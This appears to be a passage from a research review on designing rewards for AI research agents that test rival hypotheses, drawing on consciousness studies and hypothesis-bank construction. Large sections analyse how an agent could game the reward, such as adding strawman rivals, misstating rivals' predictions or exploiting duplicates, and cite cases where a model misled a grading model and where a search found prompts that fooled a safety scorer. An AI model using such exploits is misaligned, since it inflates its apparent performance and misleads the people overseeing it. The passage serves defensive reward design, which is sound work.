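*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) examines that second skill in simulated organisms. Each organism has 20 genes that regulate one another, three external signals, three measurable traits and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The genes have invented names, so knowledge of real biology doesn't help. An agent can run up to 31 experiments before it must name the fault. It experiments by raising, lowering or blocking genes and switching on signals.

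Because the researchers controlled the simulation, they could work out which other faults would cause the same symptoms, and which experiments would tell those faults from the true one. In 43 of the 60 organisms, at least one such rival fault existed and an available experiment could rule it out. Across seven models, 24.1% of the experiments that agents chose on these organisms were discriminating, compared with 19.2% for random choice. The agents also needed experiments to learn how the genes were connected, and these don't count as discriminating, so the comparison slightly understates how well the agents chose.

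Agents ran at least one discriminating experiment in 91% of the sessions, usually with many experiments left, but only 30% of those sessions ended in the right diagnosis. This suggests that lack of evidence was not the main problem.

To find out where the reasoning failed, the team gave all seven models the same 43 records of earlier experiments and asked which of two faults was present. The models were right 88% to 100% of the time when the prompt included what each fault predicted for every experiment, and 51% to 74% of the time when it didn't. Guessing would score about 50%. Similarly, the designer of a discrimination reward could supply L's predictions of 0.85 and 0.40, or could name L and leave the agent to work out the numbers.

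The fall probably exaggerates the models' weakness. The supplied predictions came from the simulator, which had the gene connections built in, while the models had to infer those connections from about 22 experiments. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), which left little room to trace effects through 20 genes. And a simple lack of ability doesn't easily explain why Qwen 3.5 named the exact fault 77% of the time when it could choose from all the possible faults, but picked the right one of two only 53% of the time. Something about the two-way question seems to have misled it.

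The models still made mistakes when they were given the predictions. In a separate test, they saw results on which the two faults' predictions differed by less than the measurement noise. They correctly answered that the result couldn't tell the faults apart only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually picked the numerically closer prediction instead. An agent with this habit would treat inconclusive experiments as decisive.

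### Do stronger models have the same weakness?

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar gap in a chemistry task, mostly among weaker models. They gave agents 20 possible mechanisms for a catalysed reaction and five experiments to find the right one. After each experiment, software fitted all 20 mechanisms to the data and reported how well each one fit. The agents therefore didn't have to name any rivals and could do well only by choosing informative experiments. Two AI judges also scored each agent's written reasoning.

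Nearly all of the ten models kept track of which mechanisms still fitted the evidence, and most could describe how the leading ones differed. They varied much more in how well they designed experiments to expose those differences and predicted the results. In one pair of examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 considered the same four mechanisms. Gemini proposed running the reaction with very little starting material, and predicted that one mechanism would stall because it needs a second molecule of that material, while two others would continue. Mistral proposed adding some of the product, and predicted only that this might affect one mechanism and not another.

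Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the mechanism in 61% of the reactions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 52%. The success rate was 46.5% when the five experiments were simply spread evenly over the possible conditions, with no reasoning. Models that scored higher on prediction also tended to identify more mechanisms (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order).

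Better predictions did not clearly lead to better experiments. When the researchers told nine of the models to write out contrasting predictions, the prediction scores rose for all nine, but accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. In another test, they hid the definitions of the mechanisms and left only the labels M1 to M20, so the models could no longer derive a prediction from any particular mechanism. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely moved, from 61.0% to 60.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, may have been choosing good experiments in some other way, such as by using general knowledge of how reactions behave.

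The best performer was a program rather than a language model. It simulated each mechanism under 100 candidate conditions and chose the experiment with the largest approximate information gain.

A much broader audit fits this picture but can't confirm it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in eight fields and analyses a sample of the written reasoning. In 53% of the sampled runs, agents stated hypotheses without designing any test of them. In 68% they gathered evidence and then ignored it, and in only 26% they revised a belief after evidence refuted it. They ignored evidence less often on tasks that involved choosing between hypotheses, but still did so in 60% of runs.

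The audit can't show why the agents ignored evidence. Gogleva and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that a result can't count against a rival if the agent hasn't worked out what the rival predicts. The audit tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are well behind current models. In the audit, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success and the software around them for 1.5%, so the failure rates may not carry over to stronger models.

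Together, these experiments make it likely that naming rivals and writing their predictions are separate skills, and that many models up to early 2026 were worse at the second. A designer who tests only whether an agent lists sensible rivals could easily miss this weakness.

### How honest mistakes inflate the reward

Honest errors in the predictions can't cancel out for a worthless experiment, because they can raise its reward but never lower it. Suppose A and L both predict "yes" with probability 0.70 in a third experiment. Its true expected gain is zero, and the gain is never negative, so any mistake about L can only make the experiment look useful.

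| What the agent writes for L in experiment 3 | Apparent gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.70 (correct) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.030 |
| 0.90 | 0.047 |
| 0.40 | 0.067 |
| 1.00 | 0.169 |

Experiment 2 is useful and has a gain of 0.067 bits, so an agent that writes 1.00 for L would prefer a worthless experiment to it. The more experiments the agent considers, the more likely it is to have badly misjudged the one with the highest apparent gain. Training would then reinforce the mistake, and an honest error would become hard to distinguish from gaming.

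A designer can avoid some of this by having software compute the predictions. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), each rival theory comes with code that generates its predictions. Two agents each defend one theory and propose experiments whose results that theory should predict better than its rival. Code makes the arithmetic reliable, but it could still misrepresent the theory. Many explanations in biology or social science are also too vague to turn into a program.

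### Rivals that no list contains

The case for agent-written rivals is that an agent can respond to the problem it is working on, including results that nobody had when the bank was frozen. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, for example, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) asked an agent based on GPT-5.5 to explain which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favors. The agent had to record every hypothesis with a probability and could change that probability only by attaching evidence that passed a check.

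In one task, the agent considered a textbook explanation based on the electrons of the metal atoms. It initially gave this explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after seeing the evidence. The agent also proposed that differences in atomic size and bonding could order the atoms even when their charges were equal. It initially gave this hypothesis a probability of 0.45, raised it to 0.83 after two tests, and made it part of the final explanation. A bank compiled from textbooks would probably have contained the first hypothesis but might well have lacked the second. The finding concerns the computer model, and nobody has yet checked it against real materials.

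In the same study, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have judged those hypotheses well, or may not have tested them severely enough.

Newer models also compare well with written sources at proposing hypotheses. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 988 cases from expert documents such as research papers and accident reports, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models what might be worth investigating. An AI judge ranked the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 above hypotheses extracted from the original documents, and the other 12 models' answers below them.

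The result is encouraging, but an AI pipeline extracted the reference hypotheses from documents whose authors already knew the answer, so they aren't what an expert panel would write if asked for rivals. In the scientific cases each model gave a single main hypothesis, so those cases don't show how varied a list it could produce. Lists counted only in finance, computer operations and safety investigations, and in safety investigations the extracted hypotheses ranked above those from both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The judge also assessed how good the hypotheses looked, not whether they were true.

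*DiscoveryRSI* (2026) used a tougher test, checking 1,176 versions of hypotheses that its system had generated in biomedicine against papers published after a cutoff date. An automated judge found a concrete connection for 74 of them (6.3%), such as a later paper containing a suitable experiment or measurement. The later paper did not necessarily confirm the hypothesis, and a hypothesis without a connection could still be correct.

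Models may also be able to produce more explanations than they normally do. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found that every model studied kept reusing the same words and rhymes, but even very small models used thousands of different rhymes across a large enough collection of poems. A rhyme is much easier to vary than a scientific explanation, and drawing extra samples helped little in the logic puzzles. Still, Grok-4 found complex formulas once prompted for them, so its narrowness came at least partly from how it searched, not from what it could write.

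But an original rival, like an original hypothesis, has no published predictions and no outside defender the designer could ask for them.

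## How is a fixed set of rivals built from papers or expert panels?

A rival from a fixed bank can have a published record and people willing to defend it, which a rival invented by the agent lacks. Building a bank takes seven steps. The designer chooses a question, extracts candidate explanations, merges duplicates, turns each explanation into predictions, sets the weights, asks someone competent to approve the entries, and records a version and a freeze date, after which nobody adds anything. No published project appears to have done all seven to reward an agent for telling rivals apart. The evidence comes from projects that did some of them for other reasons, such as testing language models or settling a dispute between scientists.

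### Choosing the question and the sources

The wording of the question determines which explanations count as rivals. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from microfinance. People who borrow as a group, each liable if another defaults, often repay more reliably than similar people who borrow alone. One explanation is that group members watch each other and shun defaulters. Others might be that reliable borrowers choose reliable partners, or that members cover each other's bad months. A designer who asked "How does peer pressure improve repayment?" would exclude the last two before reading any papers. Anyone who already favours an answer could word the question this way without noticing.

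The number of rivals also depends on the scope of the question. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain, and a broader 2024 count of more than 200. A bank built from the 2022 list would take much less work to build, but it would omit most of the theories in the 2024 count.

Practical filters can narrow a bank further. *MATTER-OF-FACT* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) tests whether language models can judge claims from materials science. The team found 24,000 articles, kept the 4,200 that had a permissive licence, a convenient file format and a moderate length, and sampled 500 of those. These filters are reasonable for a benchmark, but a bank built the same way would lose any explanation published only under restrictive licences.

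### Extracting explanations with a language model

Bao and colleagues wanted to compare scientists' ideas with AI-generated ones, so they had to show the models each paper's puzzle without its answer. They collected 121,640 recent preprints and had OpenAI's o3-mini read each full text and write out the hypotheses, because searching for the word "hypothesis" often turned up irrelevant passages. The model then used the introduction and any review of related work to write the puzzle and some factual background separately.

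Some puzzles, such as "Does A increase B?", give away their answers. To catch these, the team had another model rephrase each of 1,000 hypotheses 20 times, then used software to score how close each rephrasing was in meaning to the original. 95% of the rephrasings scored above 0.82, so the team rejected any puzzle or background containing a sentence that scored above that threshold against the paper's own hypotheses. A bank designer could also keep puzzles separate from their answers in order to group explanations from different papers under one puzzle.

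Among the scientists who checked summaries of their own papers, 98.62% were generally satisfied with the hypotheses and 99.70% with the puzzle and background. The team dropped the other cases. These rates are good for extraction, although only about 6% of the 112,101 invited scientists took part. Being satisfied with a summary is also easier than agreeing to a set of predictions. Each scientist looked at one paper, so nobody checked whether the hypotheses from many papers made a complete list of rivals.

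The instructions to o3-mini also ruled out inferred content and peripheral assumptions. This helps keep the summaries accurate, but a bank of rival hypotheses needs some of those assumptions. For example, peer pressure can improve repayment only if borrowers know what their neighbours are doing, and a summary that omits this condition will give the wrong prediction for a city where they don't.

Human checking also has limits. An expert in materials science compared 100 of Jansen and colleagues' claims with their source papers and initially agreed with 93% of the model's true-or-false labels. After reading the model's explanations, the expert agreed with 99%. Nearly all the initial disagreements arose because the expert had missed evidence. But the explanations may have persuaded the expert as well as informed them, so the 99% figure is a less independent check than the 93%.

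Neither check covers an explanation that the model takes from a paper arguing against it. Scientists often describe a competing view only briefly before arguing against it. A designer who wants the strongest version of an explanation should extract it from a paper by someone who believes it.

### Merging duplicates

If the bank weights its entries equally, an explanation listed under two names counts twice. Similarity scores can flag likely duplicates, but a person should check the matches, because two sentences that differ only by a "not" may score as nearly identical. Comparing the entries' predictions is a better test. If two entries predict the same result in every experiment the agent could run, merging them loses nothing. The designer can't make this comparison until the predictions exist, so any earlier merging should be provisional.

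Merging too many hypotheses into one is also a risk. Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions. In one, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, supplies the content of what a person sees, while in the other it only makes the person conscious of content held further back. Finding no visual content in the prefrontal cortex would be evidence against only the first version. An outsider, or a supporter of another theory, might easily list both as "higher-order theory" and give them one prediction.

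### Turning words into predictions

An explanation can't enter the reward formula until someone has written down how probable it makes each result. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026), which audits theories of consciousness, offers a useful way to keep track of this work. It labels each prediction as explicitly stated by the theory, inferred by interpreting the text, or not found, and separately records whether the theory predicts an effect or the absence of one.

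When a theory makes no prediction about an experiment, it would be better to leave it out of the scoring than to enter 0.50 for it. Entering 0.50 would treat the theory like the "no effect" rival, which made experiment 1 look better than experiment 2. The agent would then be rewarded for testing A against a theory that predicts nothing about the result.

A research agent invents experiments, so nobody can write all the predictions in advance. The designer can fix the explanations and their assumptions, but a separate model or program has to work out the predictions once the agent proposes an experiment. Experts can approve the method and a sample of its output, but not every prediction the agent will face.

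### Cogitate: predictions that the theorists approved

The Cogitate consortium put more effort than most into deriving testable predictions from verbal theories. It organised an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of opposing theories agree on an experiment before anyone runs it, to test two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that people become conscious of something when a brain network broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex is especially important in this network. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a unified whole, and its supporters expect that network to lie mainly at the back of the cortex.

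The mathematical cores of both theories are hard to test directly, so the consortium tested the theories' claims about where and when brain activity occurs. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes how the consortium arrived at the predictions. A group met in early 2018 to list points of disagreement, and three organisers then worked with the leading theorists to specify the experiments. They registered the plan with an online archive, ran pilot studies in 2019, amended the plan twice, the second time after trials in the laboratories, and froze it before collecting data. The theorists endorsed the predictions, and the plan stated which results would count against each theory.

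Ferrante and colleagues report that 256 people took part in the first experiment. They watched for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of the other 34, who had epilepsy.

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
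|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person is seeing? | Best at the back, with nothing added by the front | In the prefrontal cortex too | The type of image was readable in both areas. The direction it faced was readable at the back but hardly at all in front. |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image is visible | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes tracked the duration. In front, none of 655 showed both bursts. |
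| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the back, for as long as the image is visible | The front and specialised visual areas, briefly | Neither pattern appeared on the agreed measure. |

The missing synchrony was the most direct problem for IIT, and the missing second burst was the most serious one for GNWT. Poor equipment probably does not explain the missing burst, because the prefrontal electrodes recorded strong responses when images appeared, and electrodes in visual areas recorded responses when the images disappeared.

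The second burst also shows how much can depend on which wording a translator chooses. Melloni and colleagues write in one passage of the protocol that GNWT predicts a burst when the image disappears, and in another that it predicts one "possibly also" at that point. The final plan made the burst a test that GNWT could fail. Suppose one person reads the protocol as implying a 0.95 probability of a burst under GNWT and another reads it as implying 0.60, while the probability under a competing theory is 0.10. If the two theories start with equal weights, the expected gain is 0.62 bits on the first reading and 0.21 on the second. If no burst occurs, the probability of GNWT falls from 0.50 to 0.05 on the first reading, but only to 0.31 on the second. These probabilities are invented. Even Cogitate's careful process produced pass-or-fail criteria rather than probabilities, so a bank designer would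 still have to supply them.

The result also depended on how synchrony was measured. The agreed measure compares the timing of brain waves and is sensitive to noise. When the researchers used a second measure, based on signal strength, the electrode recordings showed the brief connection that GNWT predicts. They had not planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence. But a bank entry that reads only "the areas synchronise" doesn't specify a measure, so it would allow either conclusion.

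### Arguing about the result

Advance approval did not lead the two sides to agree on what the results meant. The neutral researchers declined to name a winner, and each side published its own interpretation. IIT's supporters saw the results as evidence that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness, and thought that sparse electrodes might explain the missing synchrony. Ferrante and colleagues accept that this is possible, because the patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

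Others objected to the test itself. Zimmer (2025) reports in the New York Times that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has a theory of his own, wrote a review in which he thought the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Lau and others then wrote an open letter, signed by 124 experts, calling IIT pseudoscience and arguing that the experiment did not test the theory's fundamental claims. IIT's supporters replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". Another critic, Joel Snyder, said that other theories could have generated the same predictions.

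Ferrante and colleagues partly concede the last two points. They say theorists could respond to bad results by changing their claims about the brain while keeping the core of the theory, and that other theories make some of the same predictions. So advocates can agree on what a bank entry predicts and still not have settled how much a failed prediction should count against the theory.

The consortium chose IIT and GNWT because they are prominent in the literature. It left out most other theories, including the higher-order theories and recurrent processing theory, which holds that feedback within the visual areas makes content conscious. Ferrante and colleagues say that the failure to find certain content in the prefrontal cortex also challenges higher-order theories that locate it there, but advocates of those theories had not been asked to approve the prediction. Choosing theories for their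 prominence can also make them more prominent. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories again, in monkeys and mice.

### Setting the weights

The designer also has to decide how probable each explanation is before the agent starts. Counting the papers that support each one is a poor way to do this. Mudrik (2025) cites a finding by Yaron and colleagues that an experiment's methods predict which theory of consciousness it will support, regardless of its results. A theory could therefore be rated more probable because many laboratories use a method that favours it.

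Experts have biases too. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers, and the scientists judged a hypothesis more likely to be true when it resembled their own. They may sometimes have been right, since they knew the subject well, but a panel drawn mostly from one school would probably give that school's explanation too much weight. Language models aren't an obvious substitute, because ratings from the three that Bao and colleagues tested correlated only weakly with the scientists' (at most 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

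Equal weights avoid these biases but give a fringe idea as much influence as a well-supported one. A sensible precaution is to calculate the reward under several sets of weights and see whether the agent's preferred experiment changes. If it does, the reward partly reflects the designer's opinion.

### Who approves the entries, and what it costs

A theory's advocates are the people most likely to notice a careless or hostile account of it. But they also have a reason to hedge, because a theory that gives every result a probability near one half can hardly lose. Requiring advocates and opponents to agree on the probabilities before anyone sees the data limits both misrepresentation and hedging. The organisers also have influence because they decide whom to invite. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* lists three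 proponents for IIT and one for GNWT.

The same list shows how hard it is to separate a theory's proponents from the people who test it. The consortium assigned data collection and analysis to neutral teams, but one of IIT's three proponents also led a site that recorded from patients. Other people collected the data there. In a small field, the people who know enough to approve an entry often have a stake in it.

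Cogitate took 42 scientists and seven years, according to Zimmer. Building a bank would take less time, because much of Cogitate's went on brain recordings, pandemic delays, analysis and peer review. Designing the experiment and testing the equipment took about two years, and this work produced only three pairs of predictions for the first experiment. A bank with 22 theories and ten possible experiments would need 220 predictions, each with a probability. Few designers could take as much care over all of them as Cogitate did, so they might reserve that care for the rivals that matter most and have one or two specialists check the rest.

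### Recording the version and the freeze date

Cogitate's plan went through at least four versions. The organisers fixed the predictions before collecting data but left some analysis methods open. They used about a third of the MRI and magnetic recordings to choose those methods, registered the choices, and then tested the theories on the rest. A bank designer could also freeze the explanations first and the scoring program later, provided nobody changes either after seeing the agent's scores. Anyone who can edit the bank then can make the agent look better or worse by changing a single probability.

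Each entry also needs its own date. Jansen and colleagues dated every claim by its source paper's first appearance, so that they could test models using only earlier information. With this date and the freeze date, a designer can tell whether a missing explanation was left out of the bank or arose after the freeze. Recording the version of each theory also helps, since a theorist may revise a failed prediction and keep the theory's name.

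### What the literature leaves out and what it keeps

A designer could follow all seven steps carefully and still inherit gaps in the published record, such as missing negative results. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers published between 2010 and 2025 for statements that something had no effect or no relationship. On average, 74% of the abstracts in medicine and 77% in the social sciences contained none. These figures don't show how many negative results went unpublished, and some papers may report theirs outside the abstract. Bao and colleagues also point to knowledge that rarely reaches a paper, including abandoned notebooks and informal "kill lists" of ideas that laboratories have tried and dropped. Without this information, a designer will give some explanations too much weight.

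A language model can't easily fill this gap. Jansen and colleagues needed false claims for their benchmark, but papers mostly state positive claims, so they had a model write a false counterpart to each true one. If a designer added rivals this way, the bank would include model-written explanations that no scientist had ever defended.

Explanations from fields with few papers are also easy to miss. Of the preprints that Bao and colleagues used, 68% were in biology and 3% in chemistry. If a biological puzzle had a chemical explanation, a search of that collection would have relatively few chemistry papers to draw on. An expert panel could correct this by including a chemist, but only if the organiser suspected that chemistry was relevant.

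Published theories also depend on assumptions that their papers don't state. For example, Cogitate's organisers had to write down the assumption that people would keep experiencing an image for as long as it stayed on the screen. If participants stopped noticing it after half a second, brain activity that faded early would not count against IIT. People tend to notice such assumptions when they design an experiment, so a designer who only reads papers may never learn of them.

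The literature also contains theories that nobody now defends. A paper remains available after its authors have changed their minds, and a program that extracts its hypothesis may find no sign that they did. Experts are more likely to know which theories have been abandoned, though they may also dismiss a good idea because it is out of fashion. A designer who relies on papers alone should at least look for a recent defence of each explanation, since a discredited rival can distort the score much as a strawman does.

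## Which ways of gaming the reward does a fixed set leave open?

A fixed set stops the agent from adding the strawman S, listing it three times in different words, or deleting L, the serious rival. But the agent still chooses the experiment and usually the hypothesis under test. Depending on the design, it may also choose the question, write the rivals' predictions or set their weights. Any of these choices can raise the reward without making the experiment better.

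No published study appears to have measured how often research agents exploit a fixed set of hypotheses. The argument that they could is based on worked calculations, the statistics of experimental design, and examples of AI systems gaming similar scores.

### When the strawman is already in the bank

Suppose S is a discredited theory that the designer took from an old paper, so the bank contains both L and S. Testing A against each separately gives two gains per experiment, which the designer has to combine into one reward.

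| | Experiment 1 (bits) | Experiment 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain against L | 0.004 | 0.067 |
| Gain against S | 0.531 | 0.008 |
| Average of the two | 0.268 | 0.037 |
| Largest of the two | 0.531 | 0.067 |
| Smallest of the two | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The average makes experiment 1 worth about seven times as much as experiment 2. The agent doesn't need to misreport anything, because the bank itself rewards the useless experiment. Taking the largest gain instead is no better, because it has the same effect as letting the agent choose which listed rival counts, and the agent would choose S.

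Statisticians have debated a similar problem with several standard criteria, which add up the differences between every pair of models. Olofsson and colleagues describe a 2010 objection that such sums favour experiments that split the models into clumps without separating the models within each clump. Experiment 1 does this, separating A and L from S but not from each other. Others argue that separating two groups cleanly can be more useful than partly separating every model. That is reasonable when both groups are credible, but here one is a discredited theory.

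Some existing agents use a measure with the same weakness. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for scientific laws by running experiments on which its candidate equations disagree most. It measures disagreement by the spread of the predictions on a logarithmic scale, counting every equation equally. Suppose four of five equations agree about an experiment and the fifth predicts a rate a hundred times higher. The spread is more than twice as large as in an experiment where the five predictions are evenly spaced over a tenfold range, even though the second experiment would separate all five. The system first discards equations that won't run or make clearly nonsensical predictions. This would remove the worst strawmen, but a discredited theory can still produce sensible-looking numbers.

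### The smallest gain

Using the smallest gain as the reward reverses the choice, since the reward is 0.008 bits for experiment 2 and 0.004 for experiment 1. An extra rival can never raise the reward under this rule, but it can lower it. Adding S cuts the reward for experiment 2 from 0.067 to 0.008 bits. Experiment 2's remaining advantage is so small that a minor error can reverse it. If someone wrote 0.80 instead of 0.85 as L's prediction for experiment 1, the smallest gain for that experiment would rise to 0.014 bits.

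The rule fails completely if the bank contains a rival that makes the same predictions as A in every available experiment. The smallest gain is then always zero, however well an experiment separates A from L, so the agent has no reason to prefer one experiment over another. Such a rival could be A in different words, or a different mechanism with the same observable effects. The designer can leave it out of the calculation, but any success then supports only the claim that either A or that rival is true.

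A rival nearly identical to A causes almost as much trouble. *An equivalence theorem for design optimality with respect to a multi-objective criterion* (Tommasi, Rodríguez-Díaz and López-Fidalgo, 2023) uses a standard remedy, dividing each score by the best score any design could achieve on the same comparison. The result is called an efficiency. An efficiency of 50% means that the design needs twice as many observations as the best one for that comparison (*Optimal designs for discriminating between dose-response models in toxicology studies*, 2010). In an example with four toxicology models, the best compromise design had efficiencies of 68% to 87% on four pairwise comparisons, so the worst of these needed about one and a half times as many observations as it would with its own best design.

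Using efficiencies, the percentage of the best available gain that each experiment achieves, would make matters worse in the running example. Experiment 1 achieves 6% against L and 100% against S, while experiment 2 achieves 100% against L and 1.5% against S. Comparing the smallest efficiencies, 6% and 1.5%, favours experiment 1, the useless one, again. The toxicology design avoids this conflict by spreading many observations over several doses, but an agent scored on one experiment has to choose between experiments 1 and 2.

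Tommasi and colleagues further prove that the design with the largest minimum efficiency also maximizes some weighted average of the efficiencies. In the toxicology example, all the weight falls on the two comparisons with the lowest efficiency. Maximizing the minimum therefore gives the most influence to the rivals that are hardest to test, whether or not they are plausible.

### Weights that follow the evidence

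A designer can instead use plausibility, weighting each rival by how well it fits existing data. Suppose two earlier runs of experiment 1 both came out "yes". That pair of results has a probability of 0.72 under L and 0.01 under S. If the two rivals started with equal weight, S's share falls from 50% to 1.4%. The weighted average of the gains is then 0.011 bits for experiment 1 and 0.066 bits for experiment 2, so the agent chooses experiment 2, the useful one, and gets nearly the full reward for it.

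This seems the best general answer to discredited theories, but it needs data, so it doesn't help with a new question. A theory can also fit badly because someone made a wrong assumption about the instruments. Murphy's system, which weights equations by fit, cuts its list to six once one equation fits well and has more than 90% of the weight. Murphy points out that this can discard an equation that would have become useful later, and that the system assigns no weight to equations nobody has proposed.

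Olofsson and colleagues also report the objection that the same observations can produce different weights if they arrive in a different order. An agent that chooses the order of its experiments could then influence the weights. Testing each rival's fit separately avoids comparing weights, but it will reject good theories if the designer has underestimated the measurement noise.

The agent shouldn't set the weights itself. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classifies the failures of an agent based on a small Gemini model in simulated physics and enzyme chemistry. In about a quarter of them, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but didn't revise its belief. Stronger models may do this less often, but an agent that gets more reward when S looks credible also has an incentive to make the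 same mistake.

### Foolish predictions for a respectable rival

A bank that supplies only the rivals' names gives little protection if the agent writes their predictions. The agent can still write 0.10 for L in experiment 1, as it could with its own list. The smallest-gain rule doesn't help, because L and S then both appear to predict 0.10 and the smallest gain is 0.531 bits.

The countermeasure is to have someone else write the predictions. That will usually be a separate language model, since experts can't respond to every experiment the agent invents. But the agent may be able to mislead that model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ACES in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another identified the skills each puzzle required. In one test, the first model labelled simple puzzles as needing advanced skills in its comments, and the second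 model repeated those labels, which made the collection look varied when it wasn't. The researchers solved the problem by showing the second model only the code. Similarly, a model that predicts results for L should see the bank's entry and the experimental procedure, without the agent's commentary on either.

Hiding the commentary doesn't remove the risk, because the agent still chooses the experiment. Dharna and colleagues describe another case, in which a program searched for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely. The program also found prompts that made the scoring model mistake safe responses for unsafe ones, and it filled its collection with them. A research agent could likewise drift towards unusual experiments on which the outside model misjudges L. Dharna and colleagues found that a judge that compared responses was harder to fool than one that scored them one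 at a time. A designer could also ask two unrelated models for L's predictions and use whichever gives the smaller gain, but this doubles the work and penalises experiments on which the models disagree for reasons other than gaming.

### Credit for near-duplicates

An agent can't add duplicates to a frozen bank, but it can choose experiments that exploit duplicates already there. If the bank lists three versions of S alongside L, and the designer adds up the gains, experiment 1 earns 1.597 bits. A yes/no result can't carry more than 1 bit, so this total can't be a measure of information. Averaging the gains brings the figure below 1 bit but still favours experiment 1, by 0.399 bits to 0.023.

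The same problem arises when scientists average the predictions of several models. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) considers one distinctive model alongside nine that are nearly identical. With equal weights, the nine would receive 90% of the total weight even though they represent essentially one idea. It also mentions a climate study with about 40 models, in which researchers had to estimate how closely the models were related before weighting them. Weighting models by how well they fit the data doesn't solve this, because near-identical models fit about equally well. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) advises against fit-based weights when the list contains many similar weak models.

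A common solution is to give each group of similar entries one share of the weight and divide it among the members, as *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) does. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a version that gives each economic theory equal weight, however many models represent it. The drawback is that each member's weight shrinks as the group grows, an effect *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) discusses. If the designer wrongly groups two different theories, each gets only half the weight it should.

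Deciding what counts as a duplicate is also difficult. Murphy's system rejects only exact repeats of an equation. Kabra and colleagues group equations that differ only in their constants, but this misses differently written equations that predict nearly the same results. Comparing predictions would catch these, though two theories that agree on today's experiments may disagree on one nobody has thought of yet.

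### Repeating a settled distinction

If the designer freezes the weights along with the names, the agent can collect the full reward against S every time it repeats experiment 1, just as it could by resetting the weights itself. The standard formula for choosing experiments assumes that the weights aren't frozen. *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022) notes that they have to be updated to reflect the data already observed. The designer should therefore freeze only the bank's starting weights and have a program update them after each result.

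Some systems stop looking for disagreements once a question seems settled. Kabra and colleagues' system does this when a confidence score passes 0.9. The score measures how stable the leading equation's predictions are when the program refits it to resampled data, so a wrong equation with stable predictions could pass.

*Pro² Agent* (2026) chooses what to work on using a simpler discount, which divides its belief in an idea by one plus the number of previous attempts at the same problem. After three attempts, the idea's priority is a quarter of its original value, whether or not those attempts settled anything.

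Any such rule discourages replication. If A has reached a probability of 0.99 against S, repeating experiment 1 earns only 0.025 bits, even though a repeat might reveal that the first results came from a faulty instrument. Yu and colleagues observe that an unexpected result can reopen a question that seemed settled. A designer who wants replications will probably have to reward them separately.

### Choosing the question or the hypothesis

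The agent can also look for a question on which the bank is weak. If one question has L as its only rival and another has only S, the agent can earn at most 0.067 bits on the first and 0.531 on the second. Rewarding efficiency instead would remove the gain from switching, because the best experiment on each question would score 100%. But someone has to know the best possible experiment for each question, and the best one would score 100% even if all of them were useless. Assigning the questions is simpler, but it stops the agent from choosing what to study, which is an important part of research.

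Finally, the agent can make its own hypothesis the strawman. If it proposes S and tests it against L, it earns 0.459 bits from experiment 1, even if it states L's prediction accurately. Misstating what its own hypothesis predicts also inflates the reward, just as misstating a rival's prediction does.

Weighting the agent's hypothesis by fit helps with the first problem. If S has a weight of 1% and L has 99%, the reward falls from 0.459 to 0.020 bits. But the agent would then earn little for testing a good new idea that may not have much evidence behind it yet. Having someone else write the hypothesis's predictions would help with the second problem, and would take the same work as it does for the rivals.

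### Which arrangement stops which exploit

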